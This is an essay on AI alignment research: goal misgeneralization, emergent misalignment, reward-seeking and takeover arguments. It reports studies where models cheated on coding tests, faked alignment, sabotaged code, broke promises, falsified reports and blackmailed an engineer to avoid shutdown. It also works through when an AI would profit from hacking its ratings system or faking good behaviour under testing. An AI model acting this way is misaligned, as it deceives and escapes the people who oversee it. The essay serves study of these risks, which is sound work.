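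Under these rules, the behaviour that selection favours can be quite different from the one that earns the most reward on average. Suppose that people reward finishing the task in 80 percent of generations and reward only the other objective in the rest. A lineage whose copies always finish the task has about an 11 percent chance of lasting ten generations. If the rewards are equally large, a lineage whose copies finish the task 80 percent of the time grows fastest in the long run. RL on a single model averages rewards over many answers, so it pushes the model towards finishing the task every time. It made the game-players more decisive in the same way when they had seen enough of the alternative. A company that discards whole versions of an agent after a bad month may therefore preserve a mixture of behaviours that its training would have removed.

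## Whether trained models keep proxy goals in new situations

Pope complained that the ice cream story contains no single system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. Researchers have been building such systems on purpose since about 2021, first from small game-playing agents and later from language models. They can fairly easily show that a system misbehaves in a new situation, but it is much harder to show that the system kept a goal from training and not just a habit.

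### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. A program generates the levels, so memorising one route doesn't help. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained RL agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for collecting it. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

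An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels, against 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters. Someone who saw only the 59 percent might have concluded that the agent partly wanted the coin.

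A little variety in training was enough to weaken the effect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it in the test levels, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also did well when it was elsewhere.

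The 2 percent figure doesn't hold for every task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and these agents too went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese in varying spots within a small region near the corner still relied on the corner, and this reliance faded only when the region was quite large.

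In one of these experiments, an agent developed something much like the human sweet tooth. It earned reward for opening chests in a maze, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it got distracted by the keys it already held, displayed in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the game trying to collect those. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it encountered them more often than reward.

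When training rewards two goals equally, the learner's own biases determine which one it pursues. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, though the reward had not favoured colour over shape.

The researchers tested whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall where the coin used to lie. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, it passed through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to standing beside the wall, so two parts of the agent had learned different proxies. The agent's behaviour looks more like a rule about which way to run than a desire for anything at the end of the level.

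Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether a path more probably came from an agent pursuing some reward or from a fixed mechanism. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for the path of a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck. But the test only picks the better description of the behaviour, and they say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, the learned inner search that Hubinger and colleagues described. CoinRun shows that a wrong objective can survive a change of setting along with the skill, but it gives no evidence that the agent could think of a new way to pursue that objective.

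### Bad behaviour that training never showed

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered an effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. When they changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, training on the same code did not have this effect.

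This result fits poorly with the proxy account. Trait hitchhiking can only spread behaviour that already occurs among the rewarded answers, and no training example contained a remark about enslaving anybody. Both versions of the training also reinforced the same code, but only one produced malice.

The persona account fits better. During pretraining, a model learns to continue the writing of many kinds of people and fictional characters. On this account, post-training mostly selects among those characters instead of building drives from nothing. Each training example is evidence about who the assistant is, and the model moves towards the sort of character that would have written it. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably careless or hostile, while someone who writes the same code for a teacher is just being helpful. Hostile people in human writing have other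 unpleasant traits, so a model that moves towards a hostile character picks up those traits too.

The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions. Under the proxy account, a model should pick up whatever accompanied reward in training, whereas under the persona account it should pick up whatever accompanies the trained behaviour in human text, even things that never appeared in training.

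Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why models with emergent misalignment give malicious answers to some questions and ordinary answers to others. They recorded a model's internal activity while it read the test questions, before any narrow training, and could use the recordings to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. We would expect this if narrow training brings out something already in the model. They also tried different learning schedules to look for a solution that fitted the narrow examples equally well without the broad damage, but found no strong example.

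None of this behavior amounts to a goal. A model that expresses unprompted contempt for people to a stranger is not carrying out a plan, and most of its answers remain normal.

### From cheating to sabotage

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a setup closer to ordinary training. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in a prompt or through made-up documents. Then they trained it by RL on coding tasks that Anthropic had actually used, choosing ones that were open to cheating. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to be aligned, and tried to sabotage the research project's own code. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chats,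 but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

Sabotage looks more like the pursuit of a goal than a nasty remark does. But the researchers chose the vulnerable tasks and supplied the knowledge of the cheats, so their result shows what cheating leads to once a model has learned it, not how often models learn to cheat in normal training. A follow-up on open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, also found broad misalignment, including in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. The most egregious cases came from runs that used prompts, but some of the runs that used documents had a higher overall rate of misalignment.

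How far cheating spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes tests with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Models in the Qwen 3 family learned to cheat very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for cheats. After training on some exploits, they got better at finding others only when asked, so they seem to have learned separate tricks rather than a general tendency to cheat. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried the tendency over to new problems much more readily.

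The strongest evidence for the persona account in MacDiarmid's study comes from inoculation prompting. A model that had permission to cheat still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. If rewarded actions alone had shaped the model's drives, permission should have made no difference, since the same actions were rewarded. On the persona account, permission matters because cheating is then no longer evidence of a bad character.

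Another reading is that a model rewarded for unintended behaviour learns to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly. Permitting the behaviour closes the gap between what the developers want and what they reward, so the model has less opportunity to learn this. This reading explains inoculation about as well as the persona account does, but it explains less naturally why a model that cheats would also help malicious strangers, who are not grading it.

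### What o3 did for its grader

To tell whether a model is trying to satisfy its grader, researchers need cases where what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues created such cases by changing what the model believed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at four points during one RL run that trained its abilities and included no safety training.

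The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that treated a particular claim as true. They did this rather than put the grader's wishes in the prompt because a capable model may suspect a test and respond to that. One copy of the model learned that the grader likes one style of code and OpenAI's leadership likes the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse.

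The two sets of wishes need to conflict because a model might otherwise follow one as a guide to the other. In earlier trials with one set of wishes at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. A model that follows its grader's taste might likewise be using it to predict what its users like.

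The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies. If R is how often a copy uses style f, then

Δ = logit R(grader likes f, leadership dislikes f) − logit R(grader dislikes f, leadership likes f)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)), the logarithm of the odds. Odds are useful here because a rate that is already close to 0 or 1 has little room to move. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

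Højmark and colleagues used three matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, and four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an imaginary European regulation). Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early versions to the late ones. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little or not at all. On two of the four tests they analysed most closely, the growth was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

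They then studied honesty instead of quotation marks. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
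| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The 87 percent is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it saw any documents, so the documents describing a grader that favours finished tasks changed little. The other set, which describes a grader that favours honesty and leadership that wants tasks finished, had a large effect. After seeing it, the model became honest against its developers' supposed wishes. Sensitivity to the grader can therefore produce good or bad behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

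As a check, the researchers applied the method to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's style was 86 percentage points in the model built on gpt-oss-120b, against 33 in the original. In the model built on Kimi K2.5, it was only 15 points, against 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the first model at least had learned something broader than those specific cheats.

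This is the nearest thing to a goal in any of the experiments so far. o3's behaviour reversed when its belief about the grader did, whereas a habit such as always choosing option A would stay the same whatever the model believed. o3 must therefore have had some representation of a grader and used it to decide what to do. Its reason for doing so is less clear. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. According to *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, nobody can currently tell these two motives apart in a real model. The difference matters because a model that wants approval only as a means has no reason to behave well once the grader loses its power.

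A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could. He thinks o3 wants to solve the task, and only in certain kinds of coding situations. He does expect RL to turn sufficiently capable AIs at least partly into fitness-seekers, which have the wider family of motives that Redwood described. The o3 results are compatible with his view, because they come from short programming tasks and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular settings.

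The evidence that reward-seeking grew during training also comes from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reported an attempt to reproduce the growth on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, but did not find it. This was a project for a training course, and negative results from this method are hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warned that on a new model nobody could tell whether a negative result meant that the model was not reward-seeking or that the documents were poor.

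*tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites a comparison of two 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo that differed only in that one had about three more weeks of RL. The version with more RL remarked about twice as often that somebody might be testing it. A model can notice a test without caring about the score, so this doesn't contradict the other Olmo result. Trait Selection Decomposition, from Apollo Research, might explain why Olmo and o3 differ.

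### Good behaviour that spreads, and good behaviour that doesn't

If bad traits can spread beyond their training, good ones should be able to. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. For example, a model might have to admit uncertainty about a scientific conclusion when the user would prefer a firm answer. They mixed a small number of these conversations into ordinary RL and compared the result with a model given the same amount of RL without them.

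The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests of behaviours such as deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. A model that practised good behaviour only in conversations about health also improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. When the researchers instead left out all health and science conversations, the model still improved on health tests that doctors had helped to write.

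Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to corrupt the models. Prompts that asked for a harmful persona did less damage to the model with the good traits than to the comparison model, while prompts for legitimate roles worked equally well on both. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the comparison model much worse outside medicine, but the model with the good traits hardly got worse. The comparison model in that experiment had received no RL, however, so the protection may come partly from RL in general, as they acknowledge.

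Outside researchers have reproduced the main result on one model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B for only 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved in areas left out of training and on general alignment tests, and it resisted harmful persona prompts better. Results were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough for those models and that newer models have less room to improve.

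A reward-seeking model would also score higher on an honesty test if it had learned that graders favour honesty. The resistance to corruption counts somewhat against that explanation, because it lasted when prompts and further training pushed the other way. But the tests measure behaviour, and a model with a strong habit of careful answering would pass many of them without any concern for people's welfare.

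Anthropic's experiments more clearly separate habit from something deeper. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from tests that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical method 22 percent of the time, averaged over three tests. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the AI always did the right thing, and the rate fell only to 15 percent. When the training answers also discussed the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

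The researchers then used examples much less like the tests, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The earlier kind of training had brought the rate down to about 1 percent once they enlarged the set to about 85 million word fragments. Just 3 million word fragments of advice did the same, and the model also did better on a broader automated audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the reasoning. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate went back up to 19 percent.

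Training a model directly on the test situations produces a small case of goal misgeneralization, though the habit it learns is good rather than bad. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. It had learned what to do in stories like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. It is still unclear whether the advice-trained models have learned to care about ethics, and fictional dilemmas can't settle this because they don't give a model real power.

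OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. It describes training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs partway through its development. The documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but this effect tended to vanish after later training in reasoning. The choice of documents made little difference in realistic chats and tasks. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived RL. The two studies used different models and documents, and nobody has shown which difference explains the conflicting results.

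### Characters or drives

The CoinRun agents began with random parameters and learned only from the game, so any goals they pursue came from training on reward. They had no previously learned characters for training to select from. In this respect they resemble squirrels more than language models, and they fit the proxy account well.

In language models, the results on emergent misalignment and inoculation favour the persona account, and so does the spread of good behaviour from health to unrelated subjects. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more in a dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though a drive built by reward should not depend on the character's name. They think that without enough relevant safety training, a model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it has read about how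 AIs behave, much of it science fiction. To test this, they trained a model on invented stories about admirable AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail, and the misbehaviour fell. In a larger experiment that combined stories with documents about the constitution, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent.

The persona account also doesn't easily explain why 10,000 good examples barely helped. If each example is evidence about who the assistant is, so many refusals should have pointed clearly to a decent character. A defender can plausibly reply that a refusal without reasons fits a merely cautious character as well as a decent one. But the account could then fit most results after the fact, so its defenders need to predict beforehand which examples will reveal a character.

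*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, presents another puzzle. It examines unwanted traits in a version of Gemini, including blackmail in one of these contrived dilemmas. The company fine-tunes such models on answers written by an earlier model. Removing a small set of prompts from the training data did not stop the blackmail, but keeping the prompts and having a different model answer them did. One of the seven explanations the paper considers is the persona account, in which the remaining answers may still suggest the same character. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from the output of a closely related model even when the text has nothing to do with those traits. If that is the cause, the trait comes from neither human characters nor reward.

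The o3 result is the strongest evidence for drives shaped by reward. The grader's influence on o3 kept growing during the RL run, while the influence of the other parties barely changed. The character o3 had when RL began can't easily explain this, but selection for whatever scores well explains it directly. One could also describe o3 late in the run as a character, like a student who studies only what will be on the exam, but the description adds nothing to the explanation.

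Which account is right affects how strange an AI's goals are likely to be. Characters in human writing, even villains, want things that people recognise, which supports Pope's expectation of familiar values over Yudkowsky's of weird ones. This is only partly reassuring, because one of the familiar characters is the AI that turns on its makers. The evidence that models act like these characters also comes mostly from fine-tuning on modest amounts of data, while the evidence for reward-seeking comes from a long RL run. If companies keep increasing RL, as Højmark and colleagues expect, models' goals may come to depend less on the characters in their training text and more on what was rewarded in training.

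## Whether gaining power is the change that exposes a proxy goal

The experiments with coins, hints and graders changed a model's surroundings or beliefs, but none gave a model more power over the people who trained it, which is the change that takeover stories depend on. In those stories, an AI behaves acceptably only while its makers can stop it. Gaining power is a special kind of distribution shift because a weak system can usually get what it wants only by doing what its trainers want, and power gives it other ways.

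### The same goal with better options

A customer-service AI that learned from ratings out of five might come to want high ratings for their own sake. Answering well gets it an average of 4. It could also try to break into the system that records the ratings. If it succeeded, every rating would be 5, and if it failed, the company would replace it and it would get nothing. With a chance p of success, the attempt is worth 5p on average, which beats honest work only when p is above 0.8. The AI would therefore answer customers' questions if its chance of success were one in a hundred and try to break in if it were nine in ten, with the same goal in both cases.

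Now suppose that the AI also dislikes breaking in as much as it dislikes losing 1.5 points. The attempt is then worth at most 3.5, which is less than honest work, so the AI never makes it, however skilled it becomes. But power can also increase the gain from success. If the AI could control the ratings of ten companies, and always wanted more ratings, success would be worth 50. The attempt would then be worth 50p − 1.5, which is more than honest work whenever p is above 0.11.

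Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* lists four things that decide such a choice: how content the AI is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the forbidden act, how much it minds failing, and how much it wants what power would bring. In the example, only how much the AI wants what power would bring and its odds of success changed between the first job and the second.

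In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), the list of reasons for expecting disaster that Christiano replied to, Yudkowsky makes the general point that the people who supply a reward are part of the world the AI acts on. The AI can earn a high score by pleasing them, deceiving them, or replacing them with something that gives higher scores. A weak AI can only please them, and perhaps deceive them a little.

Human tastes followed the same pattern. Soares says on Clearer Thinking that someone watching ancestral humans with a honeycomb might have had a hint of their sweet tooth, but that it became obvious only when people could make foods like Oreos for themselves.

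Yudkowsky estimates that farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and says it did not immediately separate human desires from fitness. He thinks they separated later, when a great deal of new technology, including contraception, arrived "in one very fast burst" compared with the speed of natural selection. Many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness then failed together. He expects much the same to happen with an AI whose abilities rise sharply.

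The burst was fast only compared with natural selection. Fertility fell over several generations, and developers can retrain a model in much less time. The human case therefore supports Yudkowsky's prediction only if an AI gains abilities faster than its developers can notice and act.

### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts that some AI will eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology far beyond anything in its training, and that its good behaviour will not carry over with its abilities. He calls this the "sharp left turn". The AI need not rewrite itself for this to happen. He means intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees don't, and which let humans reach the Moon even though evolution did not select them for rocket engineering.

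Soares tells a story about a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains AIs in video games and simulations to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. The AIs also answer moral questions well, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one of the AIs makes the "sharp left turn". Its training against wishful thinking carries over, but its training to accept shutdown fails, and it starts to deceive people when useful.

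His explanation is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think, because those lessons hold everywhere, so training tends to pull a system towards good reasoning. Nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers prefer. In Yudkowsky's version, gradient descent corrects a false belief because it leads to failed predictions, but does not correct a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour in training. An AI with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being shut down, which conflicts directly with what OpenMind taught it.

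The half of this argument about abilities is easier to accept than the half about goals. Even if nothing pulls an AI towards the right goals, a good goal that training had already instilled might stay unless something pushes it out. Soares needs the pressure against shutdown to do that. This pressure is real for an AI with long-term aims, but its strength depends on how much else the AI cares about, as with the scruple in the ratings example.

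Others think that good goals will carry over further than abilities. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, attributes this view to Pope and to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. A model that had learned people's preferences could likewise apply them to technologies that nobody has invented yet. Pessimists answer that knowing the preferences is the easy part, and that the model's motivation to act on them may not survive as its ideas and options keep changing.

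Soares admits his prediction is hard to check in advance. He doesn't count a model's skill at moral questions as evidence either way, and he thinks most of the early warnings he expects have already arrived, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

### What made the human leap so fast

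Pope thinks the human leap happened for a reason that does not apply to AI. In most species, whatever an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes reach the next generation. He assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genes change. Human brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, but progress became enormously faster once people could pass on what they learned.

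AI companies put most of their computing into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of small learners and deleting them, so they don't discard learning on the scale that evolution does. Pope says that to repeat the human case, developers would have to build a learner whose reward took no account of human values, give it about a billion times more computing than the process meant to steer it, and then never intervene.

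He still thinks that AI could advance quickly, by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data, but he expects smaller jumps than culture produced and more chances to experiment. He also expects alignment methods to survive these jumps. As evidence, he lists eight such methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the advances will interfere catastrophically with any of the methods. This is reasonable evidence about changes that engineers make to a model's training. But none of the eleven advances gave a model a new way to get around its supervisors, so they don't test the argument about power.

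One reader objected that humans have made at least two leaps, the second when enough modern people lived together, and that Pope's explanation covers only the first. Byrnes thinks people do more than pass on knowledge. They also judge which ideas are good and build on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new data.

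An AI can do something similar in mathematics, where a computer can check its proofs, but no such checker exists for running a business or planning a war. Byrnes expects the sharp left turn when AIs can judge and accumulate ideas in every field without a checker.

Pope's reply removes the main historical reason for expecting the change to be sudden, but it weakens the argument about options much less. An AI that gained power over ten years would still reach the point where breaking into the ratings system served its goal better than answering questions.

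### Safe inputs and dangerous inputs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the problem without relying on evolution. He calls a situation a dangerous input if it gives an AI a real chance to go rogue successfully, for example by taking control from people. Developers can safely train and test an AI only on inputs that offer no such chance, because a bad result on a dangerous one could be irreversible. They have to infer how it will behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones, and they can't learn from a catastrophic mistake. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try", and thinks most of the danger comes from it.

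People do make inferences about how others would act in situations they may not have faced. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob may never have had the chance. Developers also need the AI to behave well only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one.

Carlsmith breaks the work into four steps. Developers first get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and accurately check whether it does. Second, they make sure it isn't faking. Third, they establish that its honest good behaviour will carry over to dangerous inputs. Fourth, they write instructions that rule out seizing power, which he thinks is probably the easiest step.

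Carlsmith's example for the third step is a button that gives an AI more computing power, which would help it with nearly any task. Developers train the AI never to press the button, but the training never includes a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can test the AI by holding back fans of other teams, such as the Jets and the Patriots, and checking whether it still leaves the button alone around them. If it does, they can be fairly sure it will do the same around Dolphins fans. Carlsmith notes that this test has a limit, because fans of different teams are much alike, while a real chance of taking control may not be much like anything the developers could safely include.

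The method also assumes that the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. Suppose a developer initially thinks a new model is 60 percent likely to be sound, 30 percent likely to have a fault that testing would reveal, and 10 percent likely to be faking. The model passes every test, which rules out the detectable fault and raises the chance that the model is sound to 60 in 70, or 86 percent. The chance that it is faking also rises, to 14 percent. More tests of the same kind would change neither figure, because a sound model and a good faker would both pass them.

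Soares made the same point about ancestral humans on Clearer Thinking. Smarter people would have had more children at the time whether they cared about reproducing or only about things that led to it, so watching them could not have shown which they cared about.

Developers could offer the model a fake chance to seize power and see whether it takes it. Carlsmith doubts that this would work reliably on an AI cleverer than its testers, which might recognise the fake and wait for a real chance. He thinks changing the model's beliefs from the inside might work better than staging a scenario. The o3 experiments, which used invented documents to plant beliefs about a grader, were a modest step in this direction. Any test for faking also becomes less useful if developers train the model to pass it, since that may only teach the model to hide better. The test stays useful for longer if they only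 use it to check the finished model. Carlsmith considers the second step the hardest of the four.

He also recommends that developers increase an AI's abilities before its opportunities, making it more capable while it has no way to do serious harm, testing it thoroughly, and only then giving it more freedom. By analogy, he suggests that giving a kind person a chance to kill you and steal your money is riskier if you first give them an intelligence-enhancing drug. The advice gets harder to follow as AIs improve, because a sufficiently persuasive system might be dangerous in any long conversation, which leaves fewer safe inputs to test it on.

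### Suddenly or by degrees

Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty in aligning a superintelligence. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that this assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligent AIs and other AIs, and that the same assumption is why Sable wakes up in a single moment. The page also reproduces the opposing argument that whatever researchers learn from the weaker mind applies to the stronger one only through a theory of how minds change, which is untested until the AI has a real opportunity to betray them. The objection does not answer this argument, but if the gap were smaller, the theory would have less change to account for. Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

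A commenter on Byrnes's essay expects the gap to be short. He cites Toby Ord's estimate that the computing needed for pretraining rises as the 20th power of the accuracy desired, so doubling the computing would improve accuracy by only about 3.5 percent. Developers could then learn from each generation before building the next. He grants that better algorithms, or AIs improving themselves, could change this. Byrnes replied that scaling is beside the point, because people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains. Even so, Byrnes guesses that the transition will be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time.

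Power that grows gradually can still produce a sudden change in behaviour. The customer-service AI's chance of success could rise by one percentage point a month, and nobody would see any difference in its behaviour until it passed 80 percent. In practice some copies would probably overestimate their chances, or have weaker scruples, and act too early. AI agents have already deceived people, resisted shutdown and copied themselves without permission, though Carlsmith says they mostly did so for recognisable reasons such as finishing a task. Such failures are useful warnings if developers find and remove the cause. Developers who only punish the behaviour may teach the AI to wait, as Magma did with Alex.

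Developers could also widen an AI's freedom in stages, for instance by letting it spend small sums before large ones, and use its behaviour at each stage as training data for the next. Carlsmith thinks that getting one step right would be meaningful evidence about the method, and that a trustworthy AI could help prepare the next one.

Yudkowsky is much less hopeful. He thinks that a real chance to overthrow the programmers may not appear until conditions are already fully dangerous, and that training against a toy version would produce shallow patches. He also reasons that if faking appears about as early as a typical problem, about half the problems of superintelligence will first appear after faking does, when good behaviour is no longer good evidence. That figure is a guess made without other information. Staged freedom would still catch many ordinary faults, but it works only as long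 as people can undo the damage at each stage, and they can't do that at the last stage.

### The goal or only the means

In the ratings example, the AI had the proxy goal from the beginning, and power only gave it new ways to pursue that goal. If real proxies are like this, developers can look for them while the AI is still weak. Carlsmith points out that a determined investigator could have shown quite clearly, long before contraception, that ancestral people didn't value reproductive fitness for its own sake. Similarly, moving the coin was enough to expose the CoinRun agents' habit, without giving them any more power.

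A goal might also change as power grows. Carlsmith considers the possibility that power corrupts AIs as it does people, and that an AI able to reflect in new ways might reinterpret its values. For example, a rule against lying might apply differently once the AI understood the world better. Developers testing the AI while it was weak could not find a goal it did not yet have. This is the strongest reason to raise an AI's abilities before giving it more freedom, because developers would then be testing the same AI that they later trusted.

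But a slightly wrong motive might not fail when an AI has a chance to gain power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Those may not be the cases in which lying would help the AI gain power. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares tend to picture a leap into situations radically unlike training, and that developers might be able to make the change much smaller.

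The obvious small step for the customer-service AI is to give it a harmless way to fake its ratings. If the AI faked them, it would reveal its proxy goal with little harm done. If it didn't, it might be honest, or it might have guessed that somebody was watching.

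## Whether an AI would pursue a proxy goal without limit

The customer-service AI would have been safer if it had wanted good ratings only at its own company, because its scruple would then have outweighed the gain however powerful it became. People's desire for sugar is mostly limited in a similar way. Almost everyone likes sweet things, and many people eat too many of them, but hardly anyone devotes their life to eating as much sugar as they can survive. Most takeover stories need an AI whose goal has no such limit, or one with some other reason to take control.

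### Three ways to have enough

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for stopping at an outcome that is good enough instead of seeking the best possible one. He thought people rarely have the information or the time to find the best option, so they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above a certain price, even though they would prefer more money. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to chatbots, with a method that maximizes an answer's score on one main criterion and requires only good enough scores on the others.

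A preference is satiable if, past some point, having more of the thing adds nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of oxygen in "Can the AI be satisfied," from *If Anyone Builds It*. Divers whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but on land they don't stockpile canisters.

Theorists often describe what an agent wants by giving each outcome a number, called its utility. Utility is bounded if no outcome can score above some ceiling. An agent with bounded utility can still always want more. For example, suppose an AI gives n paperclips a utility of n/(n + 1). Nine paperclips score 0.9 and 999 score 0.999. The AI always prefers more paperclips, although no number of them scores 1.

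An AI can have a goal that is fully achievable and still pursue it without limit if it is never quite sure that it has succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint a particular car red. If it values a future with a red car at 1 and any other future at 0, then being 99 percent sure that the car will stay red gives it an expected value of 0.99. Adding a guard who raised the probability to 99.9 percent would add 0.009, and a wall that raised it to 99.99 percent would add another 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an AI with no other use for its resources would keep building defences around the car.

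A slight aversion to effort is enough to stop an AI from adding precautions without limit. If the effort of each precaution counted against it by 0.001 on the same scale, the AI would hire the guard but skip the wall. Its behavior therefore depends largely on whether training leaves it with any aversion to effort, and on how much it can achieve with a given amount. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that smarter and richer agents get more done with the same effort, so a fixed reluctance to work would restrain an AI less as it became more capable.

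### One insatiable want among many

Yudkowsky and Soares think people's wants for wealth, good experiences and admiration are less satiable than their want for oxygen. Most people would take an easy chance to become much richer, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope most would also take an easy chance to make the world much better. Somebody who has plenty of oxygen but would always like to improve the world a little more has insatiable preferences overall. Likewise, if an AI has many wants and all but one can be fully satisfied, it still has a use for every resource it doesn't yet control.

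Yudkowsky and Soares add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can never be fully satisfied. If an AI had 20 separate wants, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being satiable, the chance that all 20 were satiable would be about 12 percent. They expect training to produce messy goals, so they expect an AI with at least one goal it could never fully satisfy.

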